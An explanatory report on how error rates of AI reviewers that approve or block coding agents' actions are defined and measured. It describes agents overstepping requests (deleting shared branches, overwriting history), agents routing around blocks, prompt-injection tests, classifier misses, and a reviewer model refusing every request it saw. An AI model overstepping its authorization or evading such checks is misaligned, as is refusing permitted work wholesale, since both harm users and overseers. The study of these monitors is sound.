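# False positive rates in automated approval systems, and how errors affect trust in them

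## What is an automated reviewer, and what counts as a false positive?

An automated reviewer is software that decides, in place of a person, whether a proposed action may go ahead or whether a piece of work has a fault. Security teams have long used such software to detect intrusions in computer logs, and programmers use it to find bugs. In 2026 it also took over from users the job of approving what a coding agent does. A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that edits files and runs commands for a programmer.

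Every automated reviewer stops some harmless actions and lets some harmful ones pass. The common claim that people lose trust in a reviewer once its errors exceed a few percent can't be tested as stated. "A few percent" has at least two very different meanings, and how much people trust a reviewer is different from what they do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log in which a user asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In manual mode, Claude Code would have shown the user the command and waited for approval. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and approves or blocks each command. The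 classifier should block this one because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, while most shell commands and web requests go to review. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team subscribers, so software now reviews actions for many users unless they choose otherwise. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When it needs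 access beyond the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent can answer the request instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same actions need approval as before.

Both of these are gates, meaning that an action runs only if the reviewer approves it. Other reviewers are commenters, which only warn. For example, the tool in OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* posts its findings as comments on a proposed code change, and the programmer decides whether to act on them. One product can contain both kinds. Claude Code's classifier blocks dangerous commands, but when it flags a helper agent's finished work, it only attaches a warning to the helper's report, which Claude Code still delivers.

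The distinction matters because a false comment only takes time to read and dismiss, whereas a false block stops the action, at least until somebody finds a way round it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains that Google sorts its bug checks on this basis. A check may break the build only if it never stops correct code. Less certain checks appear as comments during code review, where Google expects programmers to weigh them and tolerates some "effective false positives", warnings on which the developer takes no positive action. Anthropic's gate has a looser standard than Google's compiler, which the company justifies on the grounds that a false block usually leads to just one retry, since the agent reconsiders and finds an alternative.

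### The four outcomes

Whether the reviewer is a gate or a commenter, each verdict falls into one of four boxes.

| | Reviewer blocks or flags | Reviewer approves or stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Correct block (true positive, hit) | False approval (false negative, miss) |
| **Good action** | False block (false positive, false alarm) | Correct approval (true negative, correct rejection) |

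Weather forecasters score themselves with the same table. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, lists hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections.

In this report, a positive is a block or a flag, so a false positive is a good action blocked or, for a commenter, a warning about a problem that doesn't exist. Some writers treat approval as the positive result and use "false positive" for the opposite error, approving a harmful action.

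The reviewer's decisions are on record, but counting its errors also requires a rule for judging whether each action was good. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each test task a list of the objects the agent is allowed to change, and counts an action as authorized only if everything it names is on the list. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The list includes only the user's own files, although the request doesn't mention ownership, so approving the deletion of a colleague's files counts as an error by the checker. But 132 of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, and it is debatable whether approving such actions should count as the checker's error.

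The ambiguity also affects which blocks count as false positives. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so blocking the branch deletion was correct under that policy even if the user would have approved it. The same block would be a false positive if errors were judged by what the user wanted.

The text of a command is also not enough to show whether blocking it is a false positive. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete old build files and recompile. It removes only the build files in one project folder, but removes the source code and the project's history in another folder with a different build script. To measure false blocks, they built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin, with the same request and command but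 harmless code inside the tool that the command runs. Any block of a twin's command is therefore a false positive.

A block in a harmless session is not always an error, because the agent may have attempted a call that the task did not authorize. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of defenses for agents that use tools, ran two guards on 1,242 harmless sessions each. The first guard blocked calls in 32 sessions, and all of those calls were unauthorized, so it made no false blocks. The second blocked calls in 307 sessions, nearly a quarter. Of its 374 blocked calls, 52 were unauthorized, 175 were legitimate but held until a step such as explicit confirmation and then allowed, and 147 were legitimate but never approved. The second guard therefore made 147 false blocks, or 322 if delays count.

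### Five percent of what?

Four rates describe a reviewer and its surroundings.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | good actions blocked ÷ all good actions |
| Miss rate | harmful actions approved ÷ all harmful actions |
| Precision | harmful actions blocked ÷ all blocks |
| Base rate | harmful actions ÷ all actions |

The false positive rate and the miss rate belong to the reviewer (on a given kind of work). The base rate belongs to the work. Precision depends on all three. Writing *f* for the false positive rate, *m* for the miss rate and *b* for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

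precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When harm is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to one. The second term in the denominator, which represents the false blocks, can then be larger than the first even if *f* is small.

Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's auto mode. Suppose a reviewer with those rates checks 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. It would block about 40 of the 9,980 good actions and about 17 of the 20 harmful ones, so roughly 70% of its 57 or so blocks would be wrong. Someone who saw only the blocks would correctly conclude that most were mistakes, even though the reviewer blocks only about one in 250 good actions.

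With a false positive rate of 5%, the reviewer blocks 499 good actions along with the same 17 harmful ones, so about 97% of its blocks are wrong. But a person who complains of "5% false positives" may mean that 5% of the *blocks* are wrong. In that case, the reviewer would block only about one good action in the 10,000.

| | False positive rate of 0.4% | False positive rate of 5% | 5% of blocks wrong |
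|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions blocked | 40 | 499 | 1 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 70% | 97% | 5% |
| Share of good actions blocked | 0.4% | 5% | 0.009% |

The two readings of "5%" differ by a factor of more than 500, so a claim that trust erodes above 5% could describe a reviewer whose flags are nearly all wrong or one whose flags are nearly all right.

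A change in the base rate can shift precision just as much, even if the reviewer stays the same. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 20, the reviewer with the 0.4% rate would be wrong in about 19% of its blocks, down from 70%. Precision measured in a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system on purpose, is therefore a poor estimate of precision on an ordinary working day.

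People tend to get this arithmetic wrong, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

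Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in both senses. His formulas define it as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but when he discusses how many false alarms a security officer can tolerate, a rate of 50% means that half of the alarms are false. Meteorologists have separate terms, false alarm *rate* for the share of non-events that draw a warning and false alarm *ratio* for the share of warnings that prove false, but they still sometimes confuse them. *Corrigendum* (2009), a notice in *Weather and Forecasting*, corrected its authors' own confusion of the two. It also reported a survey of 26 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals, 10 of which used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

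Even with the right formula, the false positive rate depends on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer looked at the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions. Neither figure is a false positive rate, which would require knowing which of the 7 denied actions were harmless.

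Users experience whole sessions rather than single actions. If errors are independent, a reviewer with a 0.4% false positive rate will wrongly block something in about a third of sessions with 100 good actions, and one with a 5% rate will do so in practically all of them. Real errors probably cluster, since a reviewer that misreads a project will keep making mistakes on it. Clustering would leave more sessions free of errors but make the affected sessions worse.

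### Trust, and what people do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Three other terms describe behavior. Compliance means acting on the reviewer's alarm or block. Reliance means taking its silence or approval as a sign that all is well. An override is a decision to go ahead against the reviewer's verdict or to reverse it.

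The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from research on alarms. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that in theory compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on how often the all-clear is correct. In the example above, fewer than a third of the reviewer's blocks are right, while 99.97% of its approvals are. The approval figure makes the reviewer look better than it is, though, because 99.8% of the actions were already good before review.

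In practice the two behaviors are partly linked. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students search blurred images for a target digit with the help of a red or green cue. The accuracy of the green cue did not measurably affect how far the students followed the red one. But when a quarter of the red cues were false alarms, the students stopped relying on the green ones as well.

When a gate blocks an action, the action does not run, so a user who disagrees has to override the block. In Claude Code, the user can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, or name the action and its specifics in the conversation, which clears some blocks but not all. The user can also leave auto mode. With a commenter, a user who disagrees can ignore the warning, and the ignored warning may be the only trace of the disagreement.

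Researchers on AI advice use "reliance" more broadly, to mean accepting any kind of recommendation from a system, and the comparisons between reliance and trust come mostly from their work. People's reliance on a system often doesn't match their trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were in roughly this position. They said AI tends to make things up and is weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. Such interviews are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also found gaps between reported trust and observed behavior across several studies. These gaps exist partly because people have other motives for relying on a system.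 Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include the wish to save time and reduce workload, which is why many people turn on an automated reviewer.

Trust and reliance therefore need to be measured separately. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends questionnaires for trust and observation for reliance, and warns against using one as a stand-in for the other. The warning is especially relevant to a gate, because a low count of overrides may mean that users trust the reviewer, but it may just as well mean that the agent worked around the false blocks and users never noticed them.

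## What error rates do deployed reviewers report?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published error rates for the software that approves their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of good actions, and OpenAI's reviewer denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. Both figures come from the companies' own employees doing ordinary work. When outside researchers gave the same products deliberately vague tasks, the reviewers blocked 10% to 37% of good actions.

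### Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are single requests to read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. File edits inside the project skip the classifier because the programmer can inspect them later in the version history. Commands on the user's allow list skip it too, but auto mode suspends the broadest entries, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review. The classifier checks most shell commands and web requests, the launch of helper agents, and changes to files outside the project.

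The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic measured. It starts with a fast filter, in which the model answers only yes or no on whether to block the action and is told to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model gets the same input again and is told to reason carefully, and this second verdict decides. Most actions pass the fast filter, so few need the longer reasoning.

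In both stages, the model checks each action against more than twenty block rules, which cover things such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logs and pushing code straight to a project's main branch. It then checks whether any of a short list of exceptions applies and whether the user asked for the action.

Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools before the classifier reads the session, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action and a web page can't insert instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a target came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. When Anthropic tried including the prose and outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal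 but goes further than the user would allow. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions. The first column below covers 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The 52 overeager actions come from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The 1,000 data leaks are synthetic attempts to send private data to an outside destination.

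| | False positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the fast filter wrongly flagged about 850 of them, and the reasoning stage released all but about 40 of those. The reasoning stage also released some harmful actions, which raised the number of missed synthetic leaks from 18 to 57 and the number of missed real overeager actions from three or four to about nine of the 52, or 17%. That percentage is rough because a single action in so small a set moves it by about two points.

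The fast filter would be safer on its own, but hard to work with. At its false positive rate of 8.5%, false blocks alone would reach the limit of twenty blocks a session after about 235 good actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier counts this as permitted, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every wording it tried did more harm than good.

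The 0.4% false positive rate may understate the rate among calls the classifier actually reviewed. Anthropic describes its sample as "actual Claude Code tool calls", which leaves open whether it includes file reads and edits that never reach the classifier. If half of the 10,000 calls had skipped review, the rate among the other half would be 0.8%.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex sends a much narrower set of actions to review, because local commands inside the sandbox need no approval. Auto-review handles only requests to leave the sandbox, for example to reach the network, edit a file elsewhere or open a new website. OpenAI says requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

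When Trębacz and colleagues described the reviewer agent, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier does. Its transcript includes the visible messages and tool outputs of the agent it reviews, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

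In OpenAI's published figures, which match the snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and 99.93% of all actions go ahead. The second figure is higher mostly because the sandbox let 9,280 of the 10,000 actions run without review. Even if the reviewer denied every request, 92.8% of actions would still go ahead.

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure misses, because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injection attacks, in which instructions planted in a file or web page hijack the agent. The 0.7% figure covers attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because it rated them as not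 serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

### Why denials are not errors

A denial rate counts correct and incorrect blocks together. In the notation of the previous section, with *f* for the false positive rate, *m* for the miss rate and *b* for the base rate:

denial rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 7 requests were harmful, to about 1%, if all 7 were harmless.

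The denial rate also changes with the work being reviewed, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's rates, an increase from 20 to 200 harmful actions in 10,000 would raise the number of blocks from about 57 to about 205.

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in March 2026. This is more informative than a plain denial rate because it compares the reviewer's decisions with users' own. The 0.9% that the reviewer denied would be its false positive rate if users had approved only harmless requests. But people often approve requests without reading them, so some of those denials were probably correct, in which case the true rate is somewhat lower.

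Customers' figures are even harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. This figure doesn't establish her conclusion that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. If errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of good actions would produce the same 10% in sessions of about 26 reviewed actions, even if none of the actions were harmful. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence but comes from only one person.

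An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built his own reviewer before auto mode existed. It approved about 90% of actions and sent the other 10% to a person. That 10% again measures how cautious the reviewer was, not how often it was wrong.

The two companies' headline figures can't be ranked either, since they differ in almost every respect that matters.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
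|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Published figure | 0.4% of good actions blocked | 0.9% of user-approved requests denied |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

A routine local command, such as one that runs a project's tests, can reach Anthropic's classifier but usually not OpenAI's reviewer. These easy approvals lower the false positive rate. OpenAI's reviewer gets fewer of them, so it could have a higher rate than Anthropic's classifier and still be more accurate. The miss rates also depend on which actions are tested, because synthetic overeager actions may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones.

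Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack agents using auto mode and Auto-review with planted instructions. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with no reviewer, so most of the difference comes from how well the agents themselves resist such attacks. The test also didn't count false blocks, so it doesn't show which reviewer is more accurate.

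### What happens on ambiguous tasks

The first independent test of auto mode found error rates far above those Anthropic reported. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for maintenance work on software systems, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. The user's aim is always clear, but the request leaves open which objects the agent may touch, how much damage a mistake could do or how risky the action is. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode's classifier judged 160 of them. It blocked 31.9% of the good actions and missed 70.3% of the harmful ones.

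The other 93 actions belonged to a category that auto mode allows without review. With those included, the miss rate was 81.0%. Every gate that exempts some actions has this kind of gap, because an agent can sometimes get the same result through an exempt action. The false positive rate doesn't reflect this gap, since an unreviewed action can't be wrongly blocked.

Ji and colleagues attribute the distance from Anthropic's figures to the workload, and simple arithmetic supports them. A false positive rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that 1% of the good actions at Anthropic were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and that the classifier blocked 31.9% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall rate would be:

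0.01 × 31.9% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.42%

The same classifier can have a false positive rate of 0.4% in one company's daily traffic and 32% on a set of hard cases. A programmer who mostly edits code and runs tests would rarely see a false block, while one who spends the day cleaning up shared servers might see them often.

Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark in November 2026 on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They also ran banking and Slack tasks in which attackers had planted instructions, and counted how often each reviewer blocked legitimate steps. Finally, they had the reviewers judge the recorded maintenance actions again, with and without a sentence stating which objects the agent could change. The table gives the false positive rates.

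| | Ambiguous requests | Same actions, judged again | Same actions, scope stated | Banking and Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% | 42% | 2% | 12% |
| Codex | 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 31% | 29% | 2% | 13% |

On the ambiguous requests, the reviewers barely distinguished good actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 10% of the good actions and 7% of the out-of-scope ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 31% and 20%. Claude Code's classifier did slightly better, blocking 37% and 46%, but chance could explain all of these differences.

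The low rate for Codex therefore doesn't show that its reviewer is accurate, because the reviewer approved nearly everything, including 93% of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers also made it review commands inside the sandbox, which Codex normally runs without approval.

Adding one sentence about scope reduced false blocks to 2% or 3% and misses from 67–92% to 8–26%. This suggests that most of the errors came from missing information about what the user would allow. These results are a best case, though, because the researchers took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would have to think of the right restriction in advance.

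A more capable model didn't help in the same way. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests that reached its reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so false blocks on the banking and Slack tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, so measuring misses alone would make the change look like a great improvement.

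Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on their 102 safe twins, which are harmless copies of dangerous tasks. It blocked the key command in four of them (3.9%). The researchers ran the classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so this figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Among the other approvers, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety model that OpenAI released for others to run, had the highest rate at 15.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the lowest at 0%, but it didn't block any harmful commands either.

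Wu and colleagues also showed that a reviewer's false positive rate depends heavily on the information it receives. Their own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it read only the conversation and the command. When they first ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gave the same model a report of what had changed, it blocked 1.0%.

### Since auto mode became the default

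Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on March 24, and Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026), published that day. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers who pay for the model directly still had to switch it on. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

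OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewer agent for Codex, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone selects the reviewer agent.

Anthropic's August and October announcements give no newer false positive rate for its classifier than the 0.4% from the spring, though millions of actions may now pass through it. They do include new figures for misses. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Neither result includes a count of good actions blocked, so it is unclear whether the classifier became more accurate or only stricter.

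The 0.4% also applies to an older version of the product. By November, the classifier that Yang and colleagues tested ran on Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also changed the classifier's information and rules, which could raise or lower the rate. The classifier is now told whether a project has unsaved work before it evaluates a command that would discard it, which should prevent some false blocks. But Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so each such block is a false positive if judged by what the user wanted.

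The people using auto mode have also changed. By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the servers linked to that project. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it blocks routine internal operations, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists the company's systems as trusted. A company that has just turned on auto mode will therefore probably see more false blocks than one that has configured it.

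Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, a figure that Vorwerck gives for all Claude Code usage. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Both figures measure only the drop in interruptions, so a reviewer that approved everything would score better on either.

### A reviewer that only comments

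*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the company's automated code reviewer. The other 47.3% would be effective false positives by Google's definition, if a code change is the only response that counts.

That figure is a share of warnings, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.4% false positive rate of the gate in the earlier example, which is a share of good actions. About 70% of that gate's blocks were wrong, so the commenter may well have the higher precision.

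The action rate is only a rough guide to precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the bug is trivial, or follow a wrong one because a coding agent can make the change in seconds. The rate also depends on who wrote the code. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may care less about improving code they didn't write.

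OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. If *P* is the probability that a comment is correct, its expected value is:

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm)

The comment is worth posting when this is above zero, which rearranges to:

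*P* > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm does further harm, such as lost patience, equivalent to wasting another 10 minutes. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth posting when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only 6 minutes, the chance has to be above 94%. If a fix saves less time than the comment takes to check, as with a typo in someone's private notes, the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct.

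## How is the false positive rate measured on live traffic?

Measuring a false positive rate requires knowing which actions should have been approved. Benchmarks include this information, but live traffic is only a log of commands and verdicts, and nobody ever determines the correct verdict for most of them. Anthropic explains where its 52 overeager actions came from, but not how it established that its 10,000 ordinary tool calls were harmless. If it assumed this because harmful calls are rare, its 0.4% counts any correct blocks as false positives, and the true rate is slightly lower.

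### Selective labels

Statisticians call the underlying problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that made small loans. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application. D'Amour could therefore check a model's decision to reject an application that an officer had approved, but not its decision to approve one that an officer had rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

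When an approval system blocks a command, the command never runs, so the log can't show whether it would have done harm. False blocks therefore leave almost no evidence, whereas a wrongly approved command runs and may cause damage that someone notices.

The gap is smaller if "good" means "authorized", because a person can compare a command with the user's request without running it. Some gap remains, though, because the effect of a command such as `make clean` depends on the folder it runs in.

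### Asking people

When the right answer is unknown, the most direct substitute is an expert's opinion on a random sample of decisions, but these opinions are less reliable than one might expect. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to grade the comments of OpenAI's code reviewer, and found that it is hard to judge a comment on code that someone else wrote and maintains. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment on her own code and then discovered, after investigating for an hour, that it was right, whereas an expert with five minutes per comment would have recorded a false positive.

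Having several experts vote removes some of the noise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest checks the model that labels content for policy violations by comparing it with the majority of three human labels. Even that majority differs measurably from a single human review. For a coding agent, voting can't supply missing information about what the user wanted.

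OpenAI's method of comparing its reviewer with requests that users had approved is useful because users know what they wanted. But many approvals are habitual, and approval from someone who would have approved anything gives no information about the action. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". In Claude Code, users accept 93% of manual prompts.

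Suppose users approve 1,000 requests by habit, and five of them are harmful. If the users' approvals are treated as correct, a perfect reviewer that denies those five appears to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, while a reviewer that approves everything appears to have a rate of zero. Measuring against users' decisions therefore overstates a careful reviewer's false positives and makes a lax reviewer look better.

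Once the reviewer is live, users no longer answer each request, so the company has only overrides and appeals as evidence of false positives. OpenAI monitors overrides, but many false blocks never reach a user. In OpenAI's snapshot of seven denials, the agent found another route after four and stopped to ask the user after three.

People who do see a mistake seldom report it. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* that Google's code checkers posted an average of 93,000 warnings a day and received 716 positive and 48 negative reactions. The negative reactions were 0.05% of the warnings and 6% of the reactions, but neither figure shows how many warnings were wrong. The people who respond also aren't a random sample, because a user whose work has stopped has more reason to appeal than one who found a way round the block.

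The same selection affects Anthropic's test of missed actions. Somebody noticed all 52 of the overeager actions in the test, and actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for the classifier to recognize.

### Whether a warning led to a change

Companies often evaluate a reviewer that only comments by its fix rate, the share of warnings that lead the author to change the code. Measuring it requires no labels or effort from the user. Luo and colleagues, who work on Amazon's automated code reviewer, argue that the fix rate is good for finding very poor rules but misleading as a measure of quality.

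One reason is that the fix rate is higher for warnings that are easy to act on. A developer can remove a password from the code in a minute, but replacing a weak encryption method may take months because other programs have to switch at the same time. The developer may therefore leave a correct warning alone. The fix rate also depends on when developers see the warnings. Luo and colleagues cite Facebook's experience that the fix rate rose from around 20% to over 70%, with no change in accuracy, when the company showed the same findings during code review instead of in a separate list.

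The fix rate also falls as people learn. Luo and colleagues followed developers at Amazon for up to 12 months after their first warning from one of five rules. One rule detects file streams that a program opens and never closes. Of the 246 developers who received this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem in the same review. Later, 62 of them wrote relevant code again, and 48 got it right without a warning. The other 14 were warned again, and only four (29%) fixed the problem. The fix rate dropped even though the rule was unchanged, because most of the people who agreed with it no longer triggered it.

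All five rules settled at a fix rate of around 20%, so the fix rate didn't distinguish good rules from bad ones. Luo and colleagues propose counting true negatives instead, meaning code that a rule covers but doesn't flag. This separated the rules clearly. Among developers with at least three relevant reviews, 19% mostly left the file-stream problem unfixed, compared with 81% for a rule about the ownership of cloud storage. The samples were small, and the researchers say they did not intend the results to be statistically significant. A true negative also shows only that developers adopted a rule, not that the rule is right.

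### Silent trials

A company can also test a new reviewer in a silent trial, running it alongside the old process and recording its verdicts without acting on them. If users still approve each command, the company can see which commands the reviewer would have blocked and what happened when they ran. A silent trial therefore reveals false blocks much better than any method available after launch.

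*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial of this kind at Pinterest, using a model that determines whether an image can skip human review for low quality. After the trial, Pinterest deployed the model, and the share of uncertain items that skipped review rose from 20% to 42% while the estimated miss rate fell slightly.

A silent trial still reveals outcomes only for cases that the live process approved. D'Amour shows that the remaining uncertainty depends on the share of cases that the live process refuses and the new one would approve. If that share is 5% of all requests, those requests could all be harmless or all harmful, and the trial doesn't show which. It also can't show how an agent would react to a block, because the agent never receives one.

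### Letting a few blocked cases through

A company can observe how blocked cases would have turned out only by letting some of them through. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, does this with payments that its software classifies as fraudulent. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. The software scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe allows a random 5% of those, each representing 20 of the 100,000, and waits to see whether the cardholder disputes the charge.

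| | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, all allowed | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50, the 5,000 released | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Score above 50, estimate for all 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Precision is 80%, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent. The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. It wrongly flags an estimated 20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

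Releasing fraudulent payments costs money, so Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The software records each payment's chance of release and later weights each released payment by one divided by that chance, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. Analysts can also use the records to test other models and thresholds without another experiment.

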